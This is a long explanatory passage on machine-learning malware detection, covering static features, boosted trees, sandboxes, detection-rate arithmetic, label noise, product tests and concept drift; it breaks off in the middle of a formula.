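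Help desks use remote-support programs such as AnyDesk and ScreenConnect to see and control an employee's screen. *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* (2023), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes thieves who used the same programs. They sent federal employees fake help desk emails, connected to their computers and persuaded them to log in to their bank accounts. The thieves then altered the account summary to show an excessive refund and asked the victims to pay back the excess. The programs were genuine, and antivirus software generally does not flag such tools. Channel Dive (2026) reports that misuse of these tools made up a quarter of the incidents the security company Huntress saw in 2025, up from 7% the year before.

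Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing kit, to imitate attacks on their own networks. Criminals use pirated copies for real attacks, including ransomware. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* attributes a two-year fall in unauthorised copies to a court order and an international police operation against the servers that criminals used. Many pirated copies are old versions, which a detector might recognise. But if a criminal has the same version as a paying customer, the file does not show which of them is using it.

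A driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware, can be dangerous even if its maker meant no harm. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can shut down security software. An attacker can install a genuine driver with a known flaw and exploit the flaw to gain that ability. Microsoft keeps a list of such drivers for Windows to block, but warns that blocking one can make devices malfunction or, in rare cases, crash the computer. It therefore weighs security against compatibility and does not promise to list every flawed driver.

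Security companies use intermediate categories for software that is neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless. Microsoft has separate classes for vulnerable software, for tools that weaken a computer's defences and for "potentially unwanted applications". It puts file-sharing and cryptocurrency-mining programs in the last class only on company computers, so the same file can be classified differently at home and at work.

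Suppose 1,000 computers have identical copies of a remote-support tool, and thieves installed 50 of them. A detector that examines only the file must classify every copy the same way, which means either 950 false alarms or 50 misses. More training data cannot help, because the detector needs information from outside the file, such as how it arrived or whether the company approved it.

### Cohen's contradiction

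Even a precise definition does not make perfect detection possible. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into their code. This definition does not require harm, and Cohen describes a harmless virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses the programs it infects to save space.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can examine every other program and always tell correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose such a detector, D, existed. Somebody could then write a program C that runs D on C itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

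- If D's verdict is "virus", C infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
- If D's verdict is "not a virus", C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result, that no perfect virus detector can exist, from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will ever finish. Evans takes any program, prevents it from changing real files, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program behaves as a virus only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Similar arguments apply to almost any other behaviour a detector might look for.

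The proof shows that every detector makes some error, but that error may not matter. If D flags C, it raises a false alarm about a program that nobody needs. A detector could still be right about nearly all the files that people receive. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, there is a detector that can recognise it, and suggested accepting both false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses. Developers of learned detectors make the same compromise when they choose a threshold.

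Cohen and Evans disagree about whether watching a program's behaviour avoids the problem. Cohen argued that it does not, because viruses use the same services as legitimate programs. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect behavioural detector. It can step in when a program tries to do something forbidden, so it does not have to predict whether the program ever will. But somebody would first have to define the forbidden behaviour precisely enough to stop every attack without blocking useful programs, and the thieves' use of ScreenConnect shows how hard that is.

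### The case for learning, and what it assumes

There are far too many new files for people to examine. *Malware Bytes* (Holt and Raff, 2024) reports that a large antivirus company's central system receives millions of files a day, while a deep analysis of a single file can take days or weeks. This volume justifies automation, but it justifies machine learning only if simpler automatic methods leave too many files undecided. Lists of hashes leave too many undecided because they miss every altered file.

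Learning also needs related malware to share structure. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 1.6 million malicious files for training and testing and identified 6,787 families, or groups of related malware, among them. Just 12 families accounted for 34% of the files. A detector trained on thousands of files from one family may well recognise the next file from that family, provided that the detector's features capture what the files have in common and criminals cannot easily change it.

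The shared structure must also be rare in harmless programs, and the training data must represent those programs fairly. Holt and Raff's team took all their harmless examples from a clean installation of Windows. Their model did very well in the laboratory, but the first outside users complained that it labelled everything as malware. It had learned to detect the words "Copyright Microsoft Corporation", so it sorted programs by whether they came from Microsoft rather than by whether they were malicious.

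Another assumption is that the labels are right. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload, and malicious if at least five unrelated products did. They discarded files that fell in between, which probably included many of the hard cases. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the verdict antivirus products will eventually agree on.

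A model may be able to flag a malicious file that nobody has seen before if new malware resembles old malware. Joyce and colleagues' detector did worse on malware families that were missing from its training data.

### What a static detector measures

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so a detector can block malware before it does any harm. The features these detectors use have changed little since 2001, when Schultz and others described Windows programs by their imported functions, text strings and byte sequences. In 2004, Kolter and Maloof added short overlapping byte sequences, called n-grams. Drebin, a detector published in 2014, applied static analysis to Android apps, using features such as the permissions an app requests.

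Researchers could rarely compare their results, partly because copyright often prevents them from sharing harmless programs. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) avoided this problem by publishing the features of 1.1 million Windows files instead of the files themselves. Joyce and colleagues' collection is its successor. The accompanying software computes version 3 of the EMBER features, which represent each file as 2,568 numbers.

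| Feature group | What it records |
|---|---|
| General | File size, entropy and the first four bytes |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in repetitive stretches and which in random-looking ones |
| Strings | Statistics on readable text, and matches for 76 words or patterns that may hint at what the file does |
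| Headers | The type of computer the program is for, its stated compilation time, and traces of the tools that built it |
| Sections | The names, sizes and entropy of the program's parts |
| Imports and exports | Functions that the program borrows from other files or offers to them |
| Code signing | The number and dates of certificates, and whether the signer issued its own |
| Parsing warnings | 88 features for irregularities in the file's structure |

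Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the possible byte values. If p₀ is the share of bytes with value 0, p₁ the share with value 1, and so on, then

H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅)

where values that never occur add nothing. A file that repeats one byte has an entropy of 0, and a file in which all 256 values are equally common has the maximum of 8. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8. High entropy can therefore indicate a *packer*, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine to restore it in memory. Malware authors use packers to hide code, but honest developers also use them to make downloads smaller.

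Section sizes provide another clue. The packer UPX creates a section that takes up no space in the file but a lot in memory, where it will hold the unpacked program. Version 3 records the ratio between the two sizes.

Imported functions indicate what a program might do, such as create files or contact a server. A model needs a fixed number of features, but the number of possible function names is unlimited. EMBER therefore uses a hash function to assign each name to one of a fixed number of slots (1,024 in the first version). Unrelated functions sometimes share a slot, and the model cannot tell them apart. A packed program may list only the few functions that its unpacking routine needs.

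Code-signing data can also mislead a detector, because a certificate identifies who signed a program but does not show that the signer is honest. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026) describes fake installers for Teams, Zoom and Adobe Reader that gave attackers remote control of victims' computers. The installers carried TrustConnect Software's Extended Validation certificate, a type that requires stricter identity checks.

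For files that are not Windows programs, such as PDF documents and Android apps, EMBER can calculate only the general, byte and string features. Joyce and colleagues found that these features, 696 numbers in total, were still enough for effective detectors.

### Adding up small votes

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and ends at a number, called a leaf value. In a *boosted* model, the leaf values from many trees are added together, and the total becomes a score in the same way as in logistic regression. The following example, with invented numbers, has three trees:

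1. Is the file's entropy above 7.2? If not, add −0.6. If so, does the file have a valid certificate? Add −0.3 if it does and +0.9 if it doesn't.
2. Does the file import fewer than ten functions? Add +0.6 if it does and −0.5 if it doesn't.
3. Did reading the file produce any parsing warnings? Add +0.5 if it did and −0.7 if it didn't.

Suppose the detector examines a packed password stealer and a packed game installer. Both have high entropy and few imports. Only the installer has a certificate, and the detector warns only about the stealer.

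| After | Stealer: total | Stealer: score | Installer: total | Installer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trees | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tree 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Tree 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Tree 3 | 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Training builds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. For a training file with true class y (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) and current score p, the remaining error is y − p. After two trees, the error is 0.18 for the stealer and −0.57 for the installer. Training therefore selects a question that separates files scored too low from those scored too high, in this case a question about parsing warnings.

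In the first tree, a certificate counts only if the file has high entropy, so the tree can learn that a packed file with a certificate is less suspicious than one without. The logistic regression example could not limit the certificate's effect to high-entropy files, because a certificate lowered every file's total by the same amount.

Joyce and colleagues' detector has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each. Every leaf must cover at least 100 training files, which stops the model from memorising the oddities of single files but also means that small malware families cannot have leaves of their own. The researchers' collection had 3,124 families with five files or fewer, which the model can detect only through features they share with other files.

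Boosted trees are still used because they train quickly and work well with very different kinds of features. In May 2026, the software company GrammaTech (2026) presented a system that uses them. It adds features from the program's machine instructions and from rules that recognise abilities such as encrypting data or using the network.

### Reading the raw bytes

Experts had to choose all of these features, and software has to take each file apart to measure them. Malware authors deliberately build files that Windows will run but analysis software misreads. A neural network that reads the bytes directly avoids this problem and can handle any file format, given enough suitable examples.

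Programs are difficult to analyse as sequences of bytes because they can be very long. Holt and Raff give the example of a 200-megabyte program, which is a sequence of 200 million bytes and is larger than CIFAR-100, an entire collection of pictures used to train image classifiers. When their team began work on the problem in 2016, researchers considered 5,000 steps very long for the networks then commonly used to process sequences.

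The team's solution, MalConv (2017), is a convolutional network that slides learned pattern detectors along the file, keeps the strongest response from each, and combines these responses into a score. The team got better results with fewer layers and wider patterns after standard advice from image recognition did not work. MalConv could process a million bytes, far more than earlier networks but only 0.5% of a 200-megabyte program. A later version removed the limit, though Holt and Raff say there have been barriers to using the design in practice.

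In Anderson and Roth's tests, boosted trees with default settings and expert-designed features detected malware better than MalConv, a neural network that learns its own features. The malicious files were fairly easy to detect, since more than 40 antivirus products had flagged each one. The result still shows that a network does not automatically find better features than experts do, at least in a format as structured as a Windows program.

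A simpler way to use raw bytes is to list sequences of six bytes and give each a weight. Holt and Raff's model of this kind took up only a few megabytes and could check a file faster than a computer could copy it. But there are 256⁶ possible sequences, about 280 trillion, and finding the useful ones in some 400,000 files took 12 machines three weeks. The team later developed much faster ways to find them. The model was less accurate than many commercial products, but some users added it to their other detectors because it made different mistakes.

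### Watching a program run

A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything, so running it can reveal what static analysis misses. Behavioural analysis assesses a program by what it does while running, often in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer that contains any damage. The sandbox records *system calls*, the program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over the network.

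A sequence model uses the order of these calls as well as their number. Suppose that a request to delete a file immediately follows 50% of write requests in recordings of ransomware, but only 5% in harmless programs. Each such pair then multiplies the odds that a program is ransomware by 10. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, four pairs make them even.

An archiving program that compresses old records and deletes the originals would produce perhaps hundreds of the same pairs. The simple model would rate it as almost certainly ransomware, because it counts each pair as independent evidence. Neural networks can use longer sequences, so they can take into account whether the program asked the user to choose a folder before it began. But they need many recordings to learn from, and running every file in a sandbox takes much more time and equipment than measuring its bytes.

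Some malware also behaves differently under analysis. It may check for signs of a sandbox, wait for a mouse click or do nothing for an hour. If the sandbox stops after five minutes, a program that waits for an hour will look harmless in the recording. Evans similarly points out that however many steps a simulator runs, some program will need one more step to finish.

A program's attempts to avoid observation can be a clue that it is malicious. Anderson and Roth describe malware that uses a special section of a Windows file to check for analysis tools before its main code starts, and the first EMBER features recorded whether a file had such a section. Microsoft classifies programs as potentially unwanted if they behave differently when security products are present. But legitimate programs may also check for analysis tools, for example to prevent copying.

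Monitoring programs on the endpoint, the computer where they will be used, makes it harder for malware to escape detection by waiting, because it must eventually act there to achieve anything. However, the malware may already have encrypted some files or stolen a password by the time the monitor detects an attack.

### How a product combines the methods

Antivirus products use signatures for known threats, and heuristics (rules of thumb written by experts) and machine learning for new ones. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, as it stood in July 2025, its Defender Antivirus checks unfamiliar files both on the endpoint and on Microsoft's own servers, which it calls the cloud. The main checks, roughly from the fastest to the slowest, are:

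1. Small models on the endpoint, each built for a particular file type, give a verdict within milliseconds. Heuristics look for similarities to known malware, and an emulator imitates a computer in order to unpack the program.
2. If the file is still unknown, the endpoint sends a description of it to the cloud, where several models judge it and another combines their results.
3. Defender can stop a suspicious file from running while it uploads the whole file. Neural networks then read its full contents and reply within seconds.
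4. A cloud sandbox runs suspicious files, and further networks classify the behaviour it records.
5. If the program runs on the endpoint, a monitor compares its actions with fixed rules. Suspicious sequences trigger an analysis by cloud models.

Running the fastest checks first saves a great deal of computing time. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reported that the first and fastest layers caught the vast majority of malware. Suppose a million files arrive and a local check takes 5 milliseconds, a cloud check 2 seconds and a sandbox run 3 minutes. If the local and cloud checks each settle 99% of the files they receive, 10,000 files go to the cloud and 100 to the sandbox. The total is about 12 hours of computing, compared with nearly six years if every file went straight to the sandbox. But a file that a fast check wrongly passes as harmless may never reach the slower ones.

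Several layers of detection catch more malware than one if they make different mistakes. If three checks examine every file and each independently misses 10% of malware, only 0.1% gets past all three. If all three miss the same files, 10% still gets through. False alarms can also add up, because a harmless program has to pass every check that can block it. An endpoint without an internet connection has to rely on its local checks.

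The later layers can also use information that is not in the file. When the fake Teams and Zoom installers ran, they used encoded commands to download ScreenConnect and other remote-support tools. Defender has alerts for such downloads and for suspicious commands sent through ScreenConnect, so it can detect an attack even if each tool is genuine. A help desk's work could occasionally set off the same alerts. Microsoft and CISA therefore advise companies to approve specific remote-support tools and block the rest.

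## What a detection rate does and does not show

Joyce and colleagues' detector catches 94.48% of malware when its threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate. Suppose a company uses it to check 1,000,000 new files, of which 1,000 are malicious. The detector catches about 945 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless files, producing 9,990 false alarms. Precision is therefore under 9%, so an analyst who checks every alert will open more than ten harmless files for each malicious one.

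If π is the share of files that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, precision depends mostly on F. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would get 999 false alarms, and precision would rise to 49% if the detector still caught 945 malicious files. But a stricter threshold also lets more malware through. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), the best detector trained on two public collections caught 97.50% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate and 91.25% at 0.1%. If the detection rate of Joyce and colleagues' detector fell by the same 6.25 points, the company would avoid 8,991 false alarms but miss about 62 more malicious files. Slightly more than half of the remaining alerts would still be false. To reach 90% precision, the detector could flag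 only about one harmless file in 9,500, even if its detection rate did not fall.

The share of files that are malware varies from place to place. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a test of commercial products led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, uses a figure of 1.16% from earlier research. At that share, Joyce and colleagues' detector would have a precision of 53%. Bridges and colleagues also estimated, from a year of logs from about 30 computers, that a detector on one computer checks about 50,000 files a year. A 1% false alarm rate would then mean 494 false alarms a year on each computer, or more than one a day.

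Their own test used equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, which makes precision look high. One product had a precision of 99.1% and another 99.9%, a difference few buyers would care about. If malware made up 1.16% of files, the same products would have precisions of 57% and 90%.

### EMBER2024 and its harder files

Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 from 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They took 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, half of them malicious, and left out near-duplicates from the same week. The files include Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. They used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, so the test files were newer than the training files, as they would be in use.

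The researchers set aside 6,315 malicious files from the same 64 weeks. Every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed these files at first, but enough products flagged them in a scan at least 30 days later. None of them appears in the training or test set. For a third test, the researchers used 2,709 files in the test set from 75 malware families absent from the training data.

They summarised the results with two scores that cover every possible threshold. The ROC score is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The ten files in the earlier example form 24 such pairs, and the malicious file scores higher in 21 of them, so the ROC score is 0.875. The precision-recall score is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the detection rate rises from zero to 100%.

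| Malicious files tested | Malware as a share of the sample | Precision-recall score | ROC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Files that every product first missed | 2.0% | 0.572 | 0.954 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.899 | – |

The precision-recall scores in different rows are not comparable, because precision falls when malware is rare. In the second and third tests, the researchers combined a few thousand malicious files with all 303,000 harmless files from the test set. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the whole test set but 0.02 on the missed files.

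The ROC score does not depend on the mix of harmless and malicious files, so it allows a fairer comparison. On the test set, a harmless file outscores a malicious one about 0.3% of the time. On the files that the antivirus products missed, this happens 4.6% of the time, about 15 times as often. These files are harder for the learned detector too, though it still ranks most of them above most harmless files. Joyce and colleagues think the ROC score makes the detector look too good here. The score gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use because they cause so many false alarms, and a detector can do well at those thresholds while catching little malware at a 1% false alarm rate.

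The fall from 0.997 to 0.899 on new families does not establish the researchers' conclusion that performance clearly gets worse. The conclusion is plausible, but the lower share of malware in the sample could produce a similar fall by itself. At a 94.48% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, precision is 99% on the balanced test set but would be 46% in a sample with 0.9% malware, even if the detector handled new families as well as old ones. The scores do suggest that new families are easier to detect than the missed files, since the detector scored higher on new families even though malware was rarer in that sample.

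The proportion of malware in a sample also distorts comparisons between file types. Among the missed files, a detector trained only on PDFs had a precision-recall score of 0.784, and one trained on 64-bit Windows programs had 0.465. The Windows detector had the higher ROC score, 0.950 compared with 0.907. Malware made up 12% of the PDF sample but only 1.3% of the Windows one.

### Labels that come from other detectors

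EMBER2024's labels come from antivirus products, so a model that scores well on it agrees with those products, which may themselves be wrong. The problem is widespread. Labels based on VirusTotal's results are common in the training data of learned detectors, including several well-known ones, according to *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026).

As *MH-1M* (2025) explains, VirusTotal reports how many products flagged a file, for instance 34 out of 72, and some products flag files much more readily than others. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so researchers have to choose how many detections a file needs to count as malware. *Maat* (2020) compared several cut-offs on Android apps that had been labelled by hand. For the newer apps, requiring three or four detections gave more accurate labels than requiring one or requiring half of all the products. The accuracy of the cut-offs also shifted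 within four months, so *Maat* advises against relying on a fixed one for long.

A study by Zhu and others, cited by Bridges and colleagues, is more reassuring. It tracked products' verdicts on more than 14,000 files every day for over a year. Individual products often changed their verdicts, but a vote among many products was quite accurate as long as the cut-off was neither very low nor very high.

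Labels that are good enough for training may still be too inaccurate to measure a very low false alarm rate. Suppose a test includes 100,000 files labelled harmless, but 500 of them are malware that every antivirus product misses. A perfect detector flags all 500, so its measured false alarm rate is 0.5%. A detector that misses the same 500 files as the antivirus products, but makes no other mistakes, has a measured rate of 0% and so appears better than the perfect one.

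Antivirus products can miss the same malware because many share software. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered 20 consumer products, eight of which use a detection engine from another company or brand in the test. Five detections could therefore all come from one engine, so Joyce and colleagues counted only unrelated products. Malware family names have the same problem. *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that tools which combine several products' answers may repeat a mistake the products share, and it takes its family names from experts' technical reports instead. These reports are better evidence, but experts can't write one for each of three million files.

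Waiting before labelling also helps, because companies keep analysing files and correcting their products. Without the later scans, Joyce and colleagues would have counted the 6,315 missed files as harmless. Any malware that no product recognised by the time of the later scan is still in the half of their data labelled harmless.

### From the sandbox to real computers

The data can mislead even when the labels are right. Researchers usually train and test behavioural detectors on sandbox recordings, but a detector on an endpoint has to classify a program by what it does on a user's own computer. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this difference. An antivirus company had recorded about a million runs of some 26,000 programs on customers' Windows computers between January and July 2018. About 900 of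 the programs were malicious. All of them had got past the company's earlier checks, which were inconclusive.

The researchers tested three published types of model at a 1% false alarm rate. The table gives the approximate detection rate of the best type.

| Recordings used for training | Recordings used for testing | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% |
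| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% |

The two lower figures may be too high, because Kaya and colleagues had so few malicious programs that they used the test data to pick the best versions of each model. When they instead picked versions by their results in the training sandbox, as a developer without endpoint data would have to, the best type of model caught only 11% of the malware on endpoints.

Much of the gap comes from the files, because a product's earlier checks deal with the easy cases and leave the behavioural model with programs that are hard to classify. When the researchers changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on endpoints, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, even though the model was still using sandbox recordings. Some harmless programs were also hard to classify. Updates to Microsoft's Defender antivirus make sensitive changes to a computer,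 and the model trained on endpoint recordings gave them malware scores about two and a half times the average for harmless programs.

Another cause is that models learn the peculiarities of a sandbox. In one sandbox, a file name connected with Spotify appeared in the recordings of 3% of the training programs, all of them malware. On customers' computers, the file name appeared in the recordings of only a few programs, and none was malicious. The models also learned to treat very short recordings as suspicious, because malware that notices a sandbox often stops early. On customers' computers, short recordings are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. Even switching from the sandbox where a model had trained to another sandbox lowered the share of malware it caught from 95% to 61%.

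Training on endpoint recordings avoids these false clues, but the same program can behave differently on each computer. The game launcher Roblox downloads a long list of files on some computers and starts a game on others, depending on what the user clicks. Malware varies more than harmless software, partly because some of it waits for commands from its operator. A model may therefore detect a malicious program on one computer and miss it on another.

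The endpoint labels were also less certain than the sandbox labels. In the endpoint test, 28% of the programs had been flagged by between one and 19 antivirus products, compared with 16% in the sandbox test. Researchers often discard such borderline files. When Kaya and colleagues did so, the detection rate of the model trained on endpoint data rose from 49% to 67%, with no change to the model. Joyce and colleagues discarded a narrower range of files, which probably also raised their figure of 94.48%.

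Kaya and colleagues tried to improve the models by making them give similar answers for different recordings of the same program, allowing for doubtful labels, and matching the mix of malware families to that on endpoints. These changes raised the detection rate from 17% to 22% for models trained in sandboxes and from 49% to 52% for those trained on endpoints. More data might help more, since the endpoint models learned from only about 500 malicious programs, and increasing the training data from a quarter of the collection to all of it raised the detection rate from 35% to 46%. An antivirus company has far more recordings. The figures are also from 2018 and from one company's customers, so they are better evidence that sandbox tests exaggerate detection rates than of how well a current product works.

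Kaya and colleagues report on the project's website that their best endpoint model detects 10% of the malware in one sandbox and 20% in the other, so training on endpoints does not simply make a model better at detecting malware in general.

### The same model on other people's files

Static detectors can have the same trouble with files from a collection they weren't trained on. Vieira and colleagues, at the Polytechnic of Porto, trained one on the 2018 version of EMBER and on BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. They then tested it on four other collections that describe files with the same features.

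| Test files | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the two training collections | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM: malware found in normal use in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO: malware made with security testers' tools | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M: a large collection, mostly from 2017 to 2019 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS: programs from 2022 that researchers disguised | 9.4% | 3.0% |

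The poor result on ERMDS is unsurprising, since the dataset uses packers and other methods to hide what its programs do. The result on SOREL-20M is more surprising. Its files come from roughly the same years as the training files, so age can't explain much of the fall. The two collections probably differ in how their files were chosen and labelled, and a model can learn the choices behind its training set as easily as it learns the signs of malware.

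After ERMDS was added to the training data, the detection rate on SOREL-20M dropped from 35.5% to 6.0%, while the rate on files held back from the training collections stayed at about 97%. A developer who tested only on the held-back files would have missed the drop.

Public collections may also be easier to classify than they look. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, found that a few dominant features bias the results on several of them. They recommend comparing any complex model with very simple ones, such as 1R, which classifies using a single feature. If one feature is enough for a high score, the score is weak evidence that a model has learned anything general about malware. Holt and Raff's model similarly did well by checking for Microsoft's copyright notice.

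### Tests of whole products

Security companies can reply that a product checks each file in several ways, so the detection rate of any single part understates that of the whole product. Kaya and colleagues give an example in which static checks catch 95% of malware and a behavioural model catches 80% of the rest, which brings the total to 99%. If the behavioural model caught only 49% of the rest, the total would still be about 97.5%, and the model would have nearly halved the number of infections. A real product's other checks had let through every malicious program that their endpoint model caught.

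Early independent tests gave this reply little support. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) reports tests by the Oak Ridge laboratory and its partners of four commercial tools, two that ran on endpoints and two that watched network traffic. On 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files, each tool caught between 34% and 55% of the malware, with few false alarms. The tools often missed the same files, so pairing an endpoint tool with a network tool raised detection only to about 60%, and 37% of the malware got past all four.

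Those overall rates depend heavily on which files the researchers included. The endpoint tool based on machine learning caught 78% to 86% of ordinary malicious Windows programs but no PDF, Office or Java files, so its overall rate was 34%. None of the tools caught any of the 199 files that were valid as two file types at once.

The test did support the main argument for machine learning. Of 403 malicious programs that had never been public, the signature-based tool caught 3.5%, and the three machine learning tools caught between 40% and 55%. The larger Oak Ridge test of 2023, with 100,000 files and eight tools, gave similar results. Of about 1,000 unpublished malicious programs, the two signature-based tools caught about 4% each, and the six machine learning tools caught between 28% and 60%. The signature-based tools were competitive on publicly known Windows malware.

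In March 2026, AV-Comparatives, which tests security software, got far better results for complete consumer products. It had each product scan 10,000 malicious files offline, then online, and finally ran the files the product had not yet detected.

| Stage | Average of 20 products | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected offline | 91.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Detected online | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% |
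| Blocked before, during or after running | 99.79% | 99.09% | 99.98% |

Panda's product had the lowest offline detection rate but stopped 99.17% of the malware in the end. Testing only its offline scanner would have been badly misleading, as the companies predict in their reply.

Panda also raised the most false alarms, 54, compared with an average of 14. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) points out that a high malware score takes no effort if a company tolerates false alarms. However, a high score doesn't require many false alarms, since Kaspersky's product stopped 99.97% of the malware and raised only two. The false-alarm figures are counts from one set of clean files, not rates, so they can't be used directly in the formula for precision.

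The difference between the Oak Ridge and AV-Comparatives results has several likely causes besides the years between them. The Oak Ridge tools had no internet connection, so they could not use any checks on their makers' servers. In the 2023 test, the researchers did not verify their labels or make sure that the malware ran properly, so a monitor may have had no malicious behaviour to detect. They also included many web pages, text files and images that some tools do not examine. Bridges and colleagues suspect that commercial tests are too easy, because almost every product gets close to full marks. AV-Comparatives has since made its test somewhat harder by removing some of the files that every product detects, starting with the oldest.

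The test still uses recent malware that is common among users, which is sensible for a consumer test. The testers stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates, so the companies had several weeks to add signatures. The 99.79% figure therefore describes protection against malware that has been circulating for a while. A bank attacked with a program written specially for it is in a position more like that of the Oak Ridge tools when they faced unpublished malware, although the bank's products would at least be online.

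## Malware that changes after the detector is trained

A detector's weights stay fixed after training, but malware and legitimate software keep changing. This change over time in the data a model receives is called *concept drift*. Because of it, a detector that worked well in January may miss much more malware by December, even if nobody has tried to evade it.

### What can change

Let x stand for a file's features and y for its true class. P(x) describes how common each combination of features is among the files that a detector receives, and P(y|x) is the probability that a file with those features is malicious. Concept drift is a change in their product,

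P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

so at least one of the two must have changed. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, calls a change in P(x) alone *virtual drift*, a change in P(y|x) alone *real drift*, and a change in both *hybrid drift*.

Suppose a detector receives 100,000 files a year, and some of them use a particular packer.

| | Files that use the packer | Malicious ones among them | Chance that such a file is malicious |
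|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Virtual drift: a gang floods the internet with packed files of the usual kind | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
| Real drift: police arrest the gang, and a few game developers adopt the packer | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Hybrid drift: the packer becomes popular with developers everywhere | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

After virtual drift, a packed file is as likely to be malicious as before, but the detector meets five times as many files of a kind it rarely saw in training, so its mistakes about them matter more. Real drift makes the old rule wrong, so a detector that flags every packed file falls from being right nine times out of ten to only one time in ten. Thieves' growing use of remote-support tools may be a case of real drift, since the files are the same and only the people using them have changed.

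An attack on a particular model exploits that model's mistakes, so a criminal who rewrites a program until one antivirus product fails to detect it may gain nothing against another. A new version of Android, by contrast, changes the apps that every detector receives. But if hundreds of criminals copy a successful trick, it also becomes part of the ordinary flow of files. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on models as an artificial worst case of concept drift.

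### Training on the future

Researchers often test detectors by *cross-validation*. They divide a collection into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the collection covers several years, the detector trains on some apps that are newer than some it is tested on. A malicious app from 2016 may then help the detector recognise 2015 apps from the same family, even though a detector in use in 2015 could not have trained on it.

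Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions in an app call which others. The scores are F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts of the whole collection | 0.91 | 0.83 |
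| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. The researchers propose three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by noticing a function that Android introduced only recently.
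3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real life. For Android, the estimates they found ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

The third rule matters because a high proportion of malware can inflate a detector's score. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test apps, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though the test apps were newer than the training apps. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test.

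To measure decay, the researchers calculate a score f for each month and take the *area under time*, or AUT:

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f₍N−1₎ + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

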